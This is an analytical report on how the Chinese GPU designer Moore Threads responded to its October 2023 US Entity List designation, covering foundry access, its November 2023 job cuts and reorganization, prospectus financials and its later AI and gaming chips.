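# Moore Threads' layoffs and restructuring after its 2023 US Entity List designation

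## Moore Threads and the US listing of October 2023

Moore Threads is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were first built to draw images on a screen, but because they carry out many calculations at once, they are now the usual choice for training and running AI models. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department added Moore Threads to the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods and technology without a licence. The company protested, and three weeks later it announced job cuts and a reorganization. The listing mattered mainly because firms like Moore Threads have other companies manufacture their chips.

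### The company in autumn 2023

Zhang Jianzhong, a former general manager of Nvidia's China business, founded Moore Threads in 2020. Its backers include the venture capital firm HongShan and a fund in which the state-owned carrier China Mobile has invested, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). Tencent and ByteDance also invested in Moore Threads.

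The fullest account of the early years of Moore Threads (摩尔线程) is the prospectus for its Shanghai share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025). The company had 1,084 employees at the end of 2022. That year it had revenue of 46 million yuan, spent 1.12 billion yuan on research and development, and made a net loss of 1.89 billion yuan, of which about 525 million was the accounting cost of share awards to staff. A single distributor bought two thirds of what it sold. Moore Threads therefore had few sales and depended on its investors' money when the US added it to the Entity List in October 2023.

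It was also "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers describe a chip's logic in code, simulate it, and turn it into a physical layout. For this they need electronic design automation (EDA) software, and they license ready-made circuit blocks, called IP, from other firms. They then send the layout file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry picks a suitable manufacturing process, makes a set of masks (stencils that carry the circuit pattern), and uses them to build up the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Engineers call the first complete run, from design file to silicon, a tape-out. If the chip works, volume production can follow; otherwise, the designers look for the fault and pay for another run. Other contractors package and test the chips and mount them on cards.

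Foundries label their processes in nanometres (nm). A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less power per calculation, so access to a leading foundry is very important to a GPU designer.

Moore Threads dates its first three GPUs to 2021, 2022 and 2023, counting from a successful tape-out or from release:

| Chip | Year | Shading cores | Tensor cores | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth |
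|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi | 2021 | 2,048 | 16 | 16 GB | 136 GB/s |
| Chunxiao | 2022 | 4,096 | 32 | 32 GB | 448 GB/s |
| Quyuan | 2023 | 8,192 | 128 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s |

Shading cores do general parallel arithmetic, while tensor cores do the matrix multiplication that makes up most of the work of AI models. Moore Threads' Quyuan chip has twice as many shading cores as its Chunxiao chip and four times as many tensor cores. The first AI card with a Quyuan chip, the MTT S4000, came out only at the end of 2023, but a GPU takes years to design, so Moore Threads had very probably decided to focus more on AI before the US listed it in October.

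In autumn 2023, ordinary buyers could get only gaming cards from Moore Threads. The MTT S70 and S80 both use the Chunxiao chip. The S80 has 16 GB of memory and a peak speed of 14.7 trillion 32-bit calculations per second; the S70 is a cut-down version with 7 GB and 11.5 trillion. Moore Threads says the S80's specifications are on par with those of Nvidia's RTX 3060 and calls it the first Chinese consumer card to support both Windows and DirectX 12, the Microsoft interface that many PC games require. But the company also reports that 24 driver updates over two years multiplied the card's performance several times over, which implies that early buyers got only a fraction of what the hardware could do. The cards also earned little; the company's own shop on the retail platform JD.com took in about 4 million yuan in 2023, some 3% of revenue.

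The manufacturer and process for these chips are harder to establish. Published specifications for the MTT S60, a desktop card that the company used to launch Sudi in March 2022, list a 12 nm process. In the prospectus, Moore Threads describes moving quickly from 12 nm to volume production at 7 nm and beyond, but does not name a foundry or match chips to processes. The company had a fourth GPU by the time of the prospectus, so this description does not settle which processes Chunxiao and Quyuan used. Caixin's report names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, as the manufacturer of the "high-performance chips", but does not break this down by chip.

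### What the rule required

A short rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, added thirteen Chinese companies to the Entity List. BIS is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls. Three of the companies bear Moore Threads' name, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai, and the Beijing entry lists eight addresses in six cities. Seven bear the name of Biren, another Chinese GPU designer. Judging by their Chinese names in the 摩尔线程 prospectus, Light Cloud (Hangzhou) and Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) appear to be firms in which Moore Threads holds stakes. The last, Suzhou Xinyan Holdings, is presumably connected to Biren.

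BIS said it listed all thirteen companies because they help develop advanced computing chips, which it argued can supply AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The only fact BIS put forward in the rule was the chip development. It did not accuse Moore Threads of supplying the Chinese military or of breaking an earlier control. By that reasoning, almost any capable Chinese GPU designer would qualify for listing, and a listed company could do little to get removed short of giving up its business. Removal is also harder than listing because a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments,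 joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

Suppliers to each of the thirteen need a licence for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export rules. This includes many ordinary American goods that can go to an unlisted Chinese buyer without a licence. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

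BIS also gave each entry a "footnote 4" designation. Under section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations, a foreign direct product rule, this expands "items subject to the EAR" to include certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology or equipment. This is arguably the most damaging part of the listing for a fabless company, because the rule applies to the foundry that makes its chips.

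All of this took effect immediately. Goods already on their way to port on 17 October could still be shipped under the old terms if they left before 16 November, but this exception did not cover wafers still in production.

### One order, step by step

Suppose Moore Threads orders a batch of Chunxiao chips from TSMC in November 2023. It first sends the layout file to Taiwan. At this stage TSMC has sent nothing to the listed company, so BIS has no delivery to license.

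TSMC then makes the masks and processes the wafers on etching, deposition and inspection machines, many of which come from American manufacturers. Roughly, the foreign direct product rule applies when the goods are the product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is such a product, and a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal. Both conditions hold here, so the finished chip falls under US export rules, although a Chinese company designed it, a Taiwanese company made it, and it has never been in the United States.

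TSMC now needs a licence from BIS to deliver the chip, and BIS will normally refuse. Shipping without one would break US law, and TSMC would risk penalties and the loss of its supply of American machines and parts. TSMC would still need a licence if it sold through a middleman, because a listed company that receives the goods at the end of the chain is a party to the transaction.

None of these steps depends on the chip's speed, so a low-end card for office computers faces the same obstacle as a processor for training AI models.

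On the same day BIS also issued limits on chips above a given performance, whoever designed them. These stopped Nvidia from selling China its A800 and H800 processors. BIS set the limits by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether a chip needed one depended on its performance per square millimetre. The limits did not apply below 1,600.

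The same calculation can be applied to Moore Threads' own figures. The S80 performs 59 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 472. The S4000 performs 98 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 1,568, just under the lowest threshold. These figures are for cards, and the Quyuan chip may be capable of more. Taken at face value, however, the figures put all of the company's first three GPUs below the performance limits. TSMC could apparently have kept making them if Moore Threads had not been added to the Entity List.

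On paper, the rule still applies if production moves to the mainland. The licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so it can include a chip sent from a foundry in Shanghai to a customer in Beijing. Mainland foundries such as SMIC, the largest, also rely on American equipment. If one of them uses that equipment to make a chip for Moore Threads, the reasoning is the same as for TSMC, and the foundry should apply for a licence, which it will probably not get.

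It is much less clear whether BIS has ever enforced this. Neither the rule nor the risk warnings in Moore Threads' offering documents mention a licence application, a refusal or a penalty involving a mainland foundry. Moore Threads does say in its prospectus that it has worked with a domestic foundry on design tools for an advanced process and on trial manufacture of key GPU blocks. It gives no dates, and trial runs are a long way from volume production. Still, the company would be unlikely to disclose this work, even without naming the foundry, if it expected the US to punish the foundry quickly. The threat of punishment is probably weaker for mainland foundries anyway, because BIS cannot readily inspect their factories and they have less American business to lose than TSMC.

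### What is known about the loss of TSMC

After 17 October 2023, TSMC could not lawfully supply Moore Threads without a licence, which BIS presumed it would deny. This restriction is well documented, but there is less evidence of what TSMC actually did.

Caixin explicitly reports that Moore Threads had relied on TSMC, lost access because of the October 2023 sanctions, and had to look for new suppliers, at the risk of higher costs and slower development. Caixin is a serious business publication with its own reporters, but this statement comes from an AI-generated English summary of its article, so the exact wording deserves little weight.

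CITIC Securities (中信证券), the broker that sponsored the share offering, was more guarded. In its formal letter of recommendation, *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025), it writes that the listing places certain limits on buying materials produced in the United States, and on buying or using intellectual property and development tools that contain US technology. It adds that Moore Threads has adjusted its supply chain and that new suppliers may cost more. The passage does not mention TSMC or any other foundry.

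This is consistent with Caixin's account. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Moore Threads says that the listing restricts its access to goods, software and technology subject to the EAR, which include TSMC wafers because of footnote 4. The letter's emphasis on tools and intellectual property also has some basis in the company's spending. In 2023 Moore Threads paid two unnamed suppliers 136 million yuan for simulation tools and IP licences, slightly more than it paid its largest wafer supplier.

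That wafer supplier is the best independent clue. Moore Threads' filing calls it only "Supplier L" and says it sold wafers and tape-out services. Moore Threads bought 289 million yuan's worth from it in 2022, a third of all its purchasing, and 131 million in 2023. Supplier L was its largest supplier in both years. In 2024 it dropped out of the top five, so purchases from it fell below 43 million yuan.

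Purchases from a foundry that stopped deliveries in October 2023 would show a similar pattern, and TSMC is the obvious candidate, though this identification is an inference. The listing cannot explain the whole decline, because purchases from Supplier L had already fallen by more than half in 2023, when the listing was in force for only the last eleven weeks. Moore Threads had another reason to order fewer wafers, since in 2022 it sold only 32% as many server-grade cards as it produced, and 55% as many desktop cards. The drop in 2024 is better evidence that supply was cut off, because the company's total purchasing nearly doubled that year while its former main source of wafers almost disappeared from the accounts.

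## The job cuts and reorganization of November 2023

Li (2023), a reporter for the trade publication JW Insights, dates Moore Threads' statement of protest to 17 October, the day the US listed the company. According to Pandaily's *Chinese GPU Start-up Moore Thread Announced Lay-off*, the company expressed "strong protest" and stressed that it strictly obeyed the relevant national and regional laws. Bloomberg reports that Biren also protested. Moore Threads' claim that it obeyed the law did not really address BIS's objection, which was to the chip development itself.

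Nearly three weeks later, on Monday 6 November, Zhang Jianzhong wrote to all staff to announce job cuts, two new departments and a three-year plan. The company meant to complete the cuts that week.

### The letter

Zhang called the US measures the "1017 incident", after their date, and wrote that they had severely affected China's whole GPU and AI chip industry. *Chinese GPU startup Moore Threads reportedly to cut jobs* (Tsai, 2023) gives this wording, relaying a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Most of the letter was more upbeat. Zhang denied that this was the "darkest moment" for Chinese GPUs. He reminded staff that they had completed three chips in three years on MUSA, the company's own GPU architecture, and promised that nothing would stop Moore Threads from building the best all-purpose GPU in China. He also wrote that government, investors and partners had given the company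 a lot of support in recent weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese GPU start-up Moore Threads to cut jobs after US sanctions*.

TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, lists the three-year plan's four aims as faster independent research, better products, wider practical use of those products, and efficient teams. Zhang presented the plan as a response to changes in policy and the external environment, but most of it would suit any chip startup. Only independent research has an obvious link to the Entity List designation, since a company on the list has more reason to develop for itself what it used to license from abroad.

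The new departments were the AI Strategy Group (AISG) and the Metaverse Computing Strategy Group (MCSG). "Metaverse" was then a popular term for shared three-dimensional virtual worlds, which need a lot of graphics processing. The two groups were meant to pool resources and put the company's technology into use, according to TrendForce's *Chinese GPU Startup Moore Threads Adapts Workforce Reduction after U.S. Sanctions* (2023).

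The two groups cover AI and graphics, the two uses of a full-function GPU, so Moore Threads was not giving up one for the other. Neither group looks like a new direction. Pandaily reports that the company was already putting 70% of its resources into software, with a focus on metaverse applications and combining them with AI. AI was also the company's main source of revenue in 2023, with complete AI clusters bringing in just over half of the total.

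### Two versions of the reason

News reports of the letter disagree about why Moore Threads was cutting jobs. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Icsmart, reported that Zhang directly blamed the US sanctions. Tsai reported that Zhang called the cuts a "routine position optimization", and insiders told Jiemian that they resulted from a normal performance review. Pandaily and TrendForce also use the word "routine", and add that the company wanted to better match people, posts and pay and to focus more on core GPU research and development.

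The three reports of a "routine" exercise all describe the same letter, and at least two of them took it from Jiemian, so they are weaker support than three independent reports would be. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the letter themselves. They report that Zhang called the cuts tough but necessary and quote him as writing that the US restrictions "severely harmed" the industry, but they do not quote him linking the two.

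TechNode probably inferred its version from the letter, without Zhang having stated it explicitly. The inference is natural, since a chief executive who mentions sanctions in a letter about job cuts can expect his staff to connect the two. Describing the cuts as "routine" is not very convincing either, because Zhang called the decision difficult in the same letter and asked employees for their understanding, which few managers do for an ordinary performance review. He also had good reason to play the cuts down, because customers and investors were watching to see whether the company would survive the Entity List designation.

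### How many people left

The best figure from the time comes from Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the plan as saying that Moore Threads would cut a single-digit percentage of its roughly 1,000 employees, or about 10 to 90 people. This was one unnamed source describing an intention, so the final number could have been different. TechNode reported that the company had not disclosed a number. For the size of the workforce, it gave only the range on the company's LinkedIn page, 500 to 1,000 employees, which is a broad size band and a poor guide to the actual total.

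Insiders told Jiemian that Moore Threads had nearly 1,000 employees in November 2023, compared with 1,084 at the end of 2022. If both figures are right, its workforce had stopped growing before Zhang wrote his letter and may already have shrunk a little.

Severance pay gives a rough check on Bloomberg's range. Moore Threads recorded severance costs of 0.7 million yuan in 2022, 19.8 million in 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024, according to the audited accounts for its share offering. It had paid 19.0 million by the end of 2023, so it settled with most of the departing employees quickly. This is consistent with a short round of cuts in November, although the accounts do not separate that month from the rest of the year.

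In 2023 the company spent 817 million yuan on wages, bonuses and allowances, or about 68,000 yuan a month for each of 1,000 employees. If 90 people shared the 19.8 million yuan, each received about 220,000 yuan, a little over three months' average pay. With only 10 recipients, the amount would be almost 2 million yuan each, or more than two years' pay.

Chinese law generally entitles dismissed staff to one month's pay for each year of service, with a ceiling for high earners, and hardly anyone could have worked at Moore Threads for much longer than three years. So the top of Bloomberg's range is far more plausible than the bottom. The number could be higher still if the company paid only the legal minimum. But some of the money must have gone to people who left earlier in the year.

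Social insurance payments are a useful guide to the size of the workforce after the cuts. Employers pay them on salaries only up to a ceiling, so at a company with high salaries they track the number of staff more closely than total pay does. Moore Threads' pension contributions rose by 45% in 2023 and stayed level in 2024. In 2024 its housing fund contributions fell by 1% and its medical insurance contributions by 6%. Local rates and ceilings change from year to year, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the average workforce in 2024 was about as large as in 2023, or slightly smaller.

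Lapsed share awards may be a poor guide to how many people left Moore Threads. The company uses employee share ownership to keep its researchers, according to CITIC Securities' recommendation of 摩尔线程, and people who resign or lose their jobs normally give up shares they have not yet earned. But one senior engineer may hold as many shares as dozens of junior colleagues, so a jump in lapsed awards could reflect many departures or only one. Awards can also lapse for other reasons, such as a missed target. Moore Threads created 306 million new shares when it became a joint-stock company in 2024, so a count of lapsed shares from that year may not be comparable with earlier ones.

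### Sales, cash and sanctions

Moore Threads had good reason to save money even without the listing. Its revenue more than doubled in 2023, to 124 million yuan, but it had a net loss of 1.70 billion yuan. The net loss was smaller than in 2022, when share awards had inflated it. Excluding one-off items, the loss grew from 1.47 billion to 1.72 billion yuan.

Moore Threads' gaming cards were not helping much. In early November 2023, TechNode found the S80 on sale for 1,199 yuan, down from 2,999, and the S70 for 899, down from 2,499, the lowest prices yet for both. The timing may be a coincidence, since Chinese retailers always discount heavily for the Singles' Day shopping festival on 11 November, but cuts of 60% and 64% are very large for cards that had been out for about a year or less.

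The company was less pessimistic about its inventory. At the end of 2023 it had written down its Chunxiao products, the family that includes both cards, by 5.8%, compared with no write-down a year earlier, so it evidently still expected to recover most of their cost. It lost money on bare chips, which cost it 36 million yuan in 2023 and sold for 22 million.

Cash was the more urgent problem. Operations used 1.16 billion yuan in 2023. At the end of the year Moore Threads had 794 million in cash, about 100 million in short-term investments and 300 million in deposits that would mature within twelve months. This was enough for roughly one more year at the same rate, but the company also owed 532 million in short-term loans. During 2023 it had raised 617 million yuan from investors, about half as much as in 2022, and borrowed almost as much again. Investors put in 5.2 billion in 2024, but Zhang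 could not have counted on that in November 2023.

The clearest sign that Moore Threads was already economizing before BIS acted is the recruitment spending in its accounts, which fell 96%, from 11.7 million yuan in 2022 to 0.5 million in 2023. Even a complete hiring freeze from October could not explain a drop that large, so management must have cut back on hiring months earlier.

But a shortage of money does not fully explain the November cuts either. An average employee cost the company about a million yuan a year, so employing 90 fewer people would save around 90 million yuan, or 5% of the annual loss. If Zhang had mainly wanted to make the cash last longer, he would have needed to cut many more jobs.

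The cuts most likely had more than one cause. The company had been hiring too fast for its sales and had already stopped. The listing then threatened its chip supply and gave Zhang a reason to reorganize at once, and perhaps also an opportunity to dismiss people he would have let go anyway. Moore Threads later spent heavily on severance without a new shock. In the first half of 2025, when its sales were growing fast, it recorded 27 million yuan in severance costs, more than in all of 2023.

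### Which staff left

The spending breakdown in Moore Threads' accounts suggests that the company did not protect its researchers from the cuts, even though total research spending rose in both 2023 and 2024. That rise seems consistent with Zhang's promise to concentrate on core GPU research and development.

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research spending | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 |
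| of which research staff pay | 668 | 801 | 713 |
| of which research testing | 73 | 61 | 294 |
| Sales staff pay | 55 | 76 | 83 |
| Administrative staff pay | 82 | 131 | 165 |

Research spending grew in 2024 only because the cost of testing rose almost fivefold. Excluding testing, it fell by 16%. Pay for research staff fell by 88 million yuan, or 11%, while pay for sales and administrative staff rose by 41 million. The cost of share awards also fell for researchers and rose for the other two groups.

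Part of the fall in research pay may be an accounting effect, because the 2023 pay figures include that year's severance. But even if researchers received all 19.8 million yuan of that severance and none of the severance paid in 2024, their other pay still fell by about 68 million yuan. This makes it unlikely that the company spared its research staff, and quite possibly they took most of the cuts.

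Zhang may still have kept his promise. The research budget covers software as well as chip design, and most of the company's resources were going into software. He could have kept the chip designers, let software developers go, and spent the savings on testing new hardware. That would count as a focus on core GPU development and would produce much the same figures. Cutting bonuses, or moving engineers to jobs that the company classes as sales or administration, would also produce similar figures. The accounts give only yearly totals for each department, so they cannot show which of these happened, or how much of the fall in research pay came from the November 2023 cuts and how much from departures during 2024.

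## New suppliers and a turn to AI clusters

In December 2023, about six weeks after Zhang's letter, Moore Threads launched the MTT S4000, its AI card with the Quyuan chip, and KUAE, a line of complete computing clusters. The first cluster had 1,000 GPUs. Moore Threads described it as China's first GPU-based computing centre for AI training and said it took 30 days to build, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-sanctioned Chinese chip start-up Moore Threads unveils GPU-based computing centre*. The company did not say which foundry made the chips and did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

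The S4000 launch came nine weeks after the Entity List designation, but an advanced chip usually spends around three months in the factory before packaging and testing. The first S4000 cards therefore very probably contain chips from wafers that the old foundry had started before 17 October. Moore Threads could evidently still finish a product, but the launch does not show that it had found a new foundry.

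### A thousand slower chips

Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, has 80 GB of memory, compared with 48 GB on the S4000, and more than four times the memory bandwidth (about 3,350 GB per second against 768). Its peak speed is roughly 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, about ten times the S4000's 98 trillion, so a cluster of 1,000 S4000 cards has about the same theoretical peak speed as 100 H100s.

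Training lends itself to this kind of substitution because engineers can divide the work. They first cut the model into pieces that fit on single cards. During training, a model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) needs roughly 16 bytes for each, or about 2.1 terabytes in all. That fills 44 S4000 cards, compared with 26 H100s. Engineers then run several copies of the model side by side, feed each copy different text, and average the corrections after every step. The time for one step is roughly

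T = W / (N × s) + c

where W is the number of calculations, N the number of cards, s the speed of each card, and c the time that cards spend waiting for data from one another. If each card is a tenth as fast, using ten times as many restores the first term. But the waiting time does not shrink with more cards. It usually grows, since the model is in more pieces and more cards have to exchange results.

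Moore Threads said its centre could train a 130-billion-parameter model in 56 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). At full speed, 1,000 S4000s could process about 600 billion tokens in 56 days. Large clusters normally lose more than half their peak speed to waiting and other overheads, and at a third of peak speed they would process about 200 billion. The claim is therefore believable, though not very impressive, since Meta had trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens earlier that year.

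Jon Peddie Research, a graphics-market analysis firm, also thought Zhang might have to lower his estimate of how large a model the centre could train in a given time.

Moore Threads has since tried to reduce the waiting. Its prospectus describes a communication engine on the chip that moves data while the computing cores keep calculating, and a mechanism that keeps the two from competing for memory bandwidth. The company claims that this brings the use of the chip's computing power close to the theoretical maximum. That may hold for a single chip under favourable conditions, but it would be extraordinary for a whole cluster.

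Software is another obstacle because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moore Threads says KUAE is compatible with CUDA, which should spare customers from rewriting much of their code. However, compatible code can still run slowly on a different chip.

Ten times as many cards also need more servers, cables, switches and electricity, and failures become more frequent as the number of parts grows. For a company on the Entity List, however, the biggest difficulty is getting enough chips. Using more cards to compensate for slower ones takes far more wafers, and Moore Threads had just lost its main source of them.

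### Replacing the foundry

Jon Peddie Research guessed that Moore Threads could "probably get wafers from the second-tier fabs", such as GlobalFoundries, and still produce GPUs comparable to Nvidia's Ampere generation. This seems unlikely because GlobalFoundries is an American company, so the licence requirement applies to it at least as plainly as to TSMC. It also stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018, and Nvidia's Ampere chips were made on 7 and 8 nm processes.

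According to its audited accounts, Moore Threads (摩尔线程) wrote off 45.3 million yuan in prepayments to suppliers at the end of 2023. A note in the accounts explains that the total includes payments overseas semiconductor suppliers had received before the Entity List designation for goods they could no longer deliver. Supplier L, the main wafer supplier until 2023 and probably TSMC, held 25.9 million yuan of the total. The company also wrote off 3.9 million yuan of production equipment, kept at a supplier's site, that the designation had made unusable.

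These write-offs make it much more likely that Supplier L stopped delivering because of the listing, and that the drop in purchases was not simply a matter of smaller orders. The amounts are small next to an annual loss of 1.7 billion yuan. Finding someone else to make the chips was the expensive part, and the change is visible in how the company paid its suppliers:

| Million yuan | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | June 2025 |
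|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayments to suppliers | 48 | 76 | 567 | 1,135 |
| of which to Supplier S2 | under 5 | 62 | 471 | 803 |
| Bills owed to suppliers | 15 | 37 | 174 | 25 |
| Inventory | 251 | 275 | 647 | 512 |

By June 2025 Moore Threads had paid suppliers 1.13 billion yuan in advance and owed them only 25 million. The prepayments were more than twice the cost of everything it had sold since the start of 2022, about 515 million yuan. The company was getting almost no credit from its suppliers and was in effect lending them money.

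Moore Threads says its prepayments rose because its business was growing quickly and needed more materials, and because "changes in the internal and external environment" required it to order early and pay part of the price in advance, as is customary in the industry. The first reason is true but cannot explain the whole increase, since prepayments grew about fifteenfold between the end of 2023 and June 2025, much faster than sales. The second is vague, though the company dates the increase from 2023, the year it was added to the Entity List.

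Scarce manufacturing capacity would explain the pattern well. A foundry with more orders than it can fill can ask customers to pay long before delivery, and a customer with no other supplier has to agree. In its survey of the GPU industry, the prospectus says tight capacity in advanced processes was lengthening delivery times for high-end chips. It also describes a Chinese rival, called only "Company N", that shipped more than 500,000 AI chips in 2024. Company N's research budget of 179.7 billion yuan identifies it as Huawei, a much larger customer that also depends on mainland foundries.

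Cash apparently remained tight in 2026. Moore Threads (2026) reported that its operations used 1.49 billion yuan in the first quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, even though the company made a small profit. Further prepayments or slow payment by customers could explain the gap between profit and cash flow. In August, Caixin's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) linked the company's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong to the heavy capital needs of Chinese chip designers, who were competing for "supply chain resources".

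### Supplier S2 and the related parties

Much of the new supply came from related parties, meaning companies connected to Moore Threads' directors, executives or their close relatives. Their share of purchases rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 6.6% in 2023 and 36.4% in 2024, then fell to 27.5% in the first half of 2025, according to CITIC Securities' letter recommending the company. One of them, Supplier S2, held 71% of all the prepayments in June 2025.

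Moore Threads withholds the names of its suppliers, so it is hard to tell what Supplier S2 sells. It could be a foundry, or a trading firm that reserves foundry capacity for others. It might instead supply the servers, storage or network switches that a KUAE cluster needs in addition to GPUs. Because the payments are so large and began in the year of the listing, the most likely explanation is some connection with chip production, but this is a guess.

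A mainland foundry could face US penalties for supplying Moore Threads, which would explain the secrecy. The prospectus mentions SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip as examples of mainland foundries but doesn't call any of them a supplier. SMIC has the most advanced process of the three, so it is the most likely candidate to make an AI chip.

Withholding the names also makes it harder for investors to judge the deals. Large advance payments to a connected company can be a sensible way to secure supply or a way to move money out of a business. CITIC found no related-party transactions that were clearly unfair or that seriously compromised the company's independence, and its access to the contracts gives that finding some weight. But CITIC was also the lead underwriter of a share sale with 389 million yuan in underwriting fees, and it listed the reliance on related parties among the company's main risks.

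An unnamed company, Supplier E, is a smaller example of how uncertain the new arrangements were. At the end of 2024 it held 77.6 million yuan in prepayments from Moore Threads and owed another 47.6 million in prepayments to be refunded. The debt was gone from the accounts by June 2025, so Supplier E presumably repaid it. The 77.6 million had hardly changed by then, and nearly all of Moore Threads' prepayments more than a year old seem to be with this supplier. An order had evidently fallen through or was running very late.

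Prepaying also exposes Moore Threads to a larger version of its 2023 loss, when suppliers could not deliver and it lost 45 million yuan. By June 2025 it had 25 times as much outstanding in prepayments, most of it with one supplier.

Inventory more than doubled in 2024, from 275 million to 647 million yuan, then fell to 512 million in the first half of 2025. Most of the 2024 growth was in raw materials, which rose from 46 million to 291 million, while finished products rose from 12 million to 88 million. The company may have been stockpiling parts or preparing for large orders, but it does not explain in the filings why inventory rose or why sales to Hong Kong almost disappeared.

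Moore Threads' accounts show that it must have found substantial new supplies after 2023, although leftover chips from the old foundry may have gone into some of its products. The goods it sold in 2024 and the first half of 2025 cost it 345 million yuan, more than its whole inventory at the end of 2023, and it finished the period with more inventory than it had at the start.

### From the S5000 to Lushan

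The MTT S5000, an AI card with Moore Threads' fourth GPU architecture, is the successor to the S4000. The company rates it at up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, around five times the S4000's speed. It lists 80 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth, about twice the S4000's bandwidth.

Part of the gain comes from FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, which matters more when a model is spread over many cards. They are also less precise, and training can go wrong if the chip rounds too coarsely. Moore Threads says its hardware adjusts the precision to the task and that it is one of the few Chinese GPU makers to have mastered FP8, keeping pace with Nvidia. The S5000's peak speed, however, is about half that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

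The S5000 also appears to change the company's position under US rules. Its rated speed gives it a score of 8,000 under the BIS performance limits, above the upper threshold of 4,800. If that speed includes calculations the chip skips because they involve a zero, as chipmakers' figures sometimes do, the score would be 4,000, and whether the limits apply would depend on the chip's size. A score of 8,000 would prevent TSMC from freely making the S5000 for Moore Threads even if BIS took the company off the Entity List, which was not the case for the first three GPUs.

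The S5000's foundry and memory supplier have not been publicly confirmed. The chip's memory figures suggest that it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most HBM, and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Memory supply may therefore limit production as much as foundry access does.

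Moore Threads announced its next architecture, Huagang, in December 2025, along with an AI chip called Huashan and a graphics chip called Lushan. It claimed that Huagang fits 50% more computing power into the same area and is ten times as energy-efficient as the previous generation. The density claim is plausible for a new design, but the efficiency claim is hard to accept as a general measure and probably depends on comparing different number formats or selected tasks. Density and power use also depend heavily on the manufacturing process, and the company did not name a foundry.

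The company promised that Lushan would deliver 15 times the performance in demanding games and 50 times in ray tracing, a technique that simulates the path of light. But no gaming card on the market is 15 times as fast as the RTX 3060, the Nvidia card to which Moore Threads compares its S80. Either the S80 runs games far more slowly than its specifications suggest, or the company chose an unusually favourable comparison. Both may be true, given how much driver updates improved the S80.

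Moore Threads followed in July 2026 with a 256-GPU system. Chipmakers build such systems to put more processors on very fast direct links, so that the pieces of a large model can exchange data without going through the slower network between servers. This is meant to reduce c in the formula above. It is a sensible priority for a company whose individual chips are slower than Nvidia's, but the benefit depends on how well the links and software work under load. GPU counts and peak speeds do not measure this, so only customers or outside laboratories that train their own models on the system can determine how large the benefit is.

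The company previewed Lushan in November 2026, eleven months after announcing it. Because the company ran that demonstration itself, a more useful test will come when reviewers can buy the card and choose which games to run on it, as they could with the S80.

### What became of the gaming cards

Lushan is also the best evidence that Moore Threads stayed in consumer graphics. A year after the job cuts, TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024) described the company as the only Chinese GPU maker with products for both businesses and consumers. Moore Threads raised 7.58 billion yuan after costs in its November 2025 share sale and planned to fund three chip projects: a new graphics chip, an AI chip, and a system-on-chip that combines a GPU with a general-purpose processor for devices such as robots.

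By November 2025, however, AI computing products brought in the great majority of Moore Threads' revenue, according to the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报's *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), although the company still sold consumer products. In the company's prospectus, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated the Chinese market for AI GPUs at 100 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast more than 1,000 billion in 2029. Its figures for desktop GPUs were 64 billion and 330 billion. Forecasts in a prospectus tend to be generous, but a company with limited access to wafers would have reason to use them for AI products even if the gap between the two markets were much smaller.

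The pace of new products also suggests that Moore Threads stayed in consumer graphics but gave it lower priority. The company says that makers of consumer GPUs release a new generation every 18 to 24 months. By that standard, its 2022 gaming chip, Chunxiao, was due for replacement in 2024, but in November 2026 the company was still only previewing Lushan. Over the same period it released the S4000 and S5000 for AI. The listing may have strengthened the case for putting AI first by making wafers scarce, but the company was already moving towards AI, and the AI boom would probably have led it in that direction anyway.

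## What the case shows about export controls

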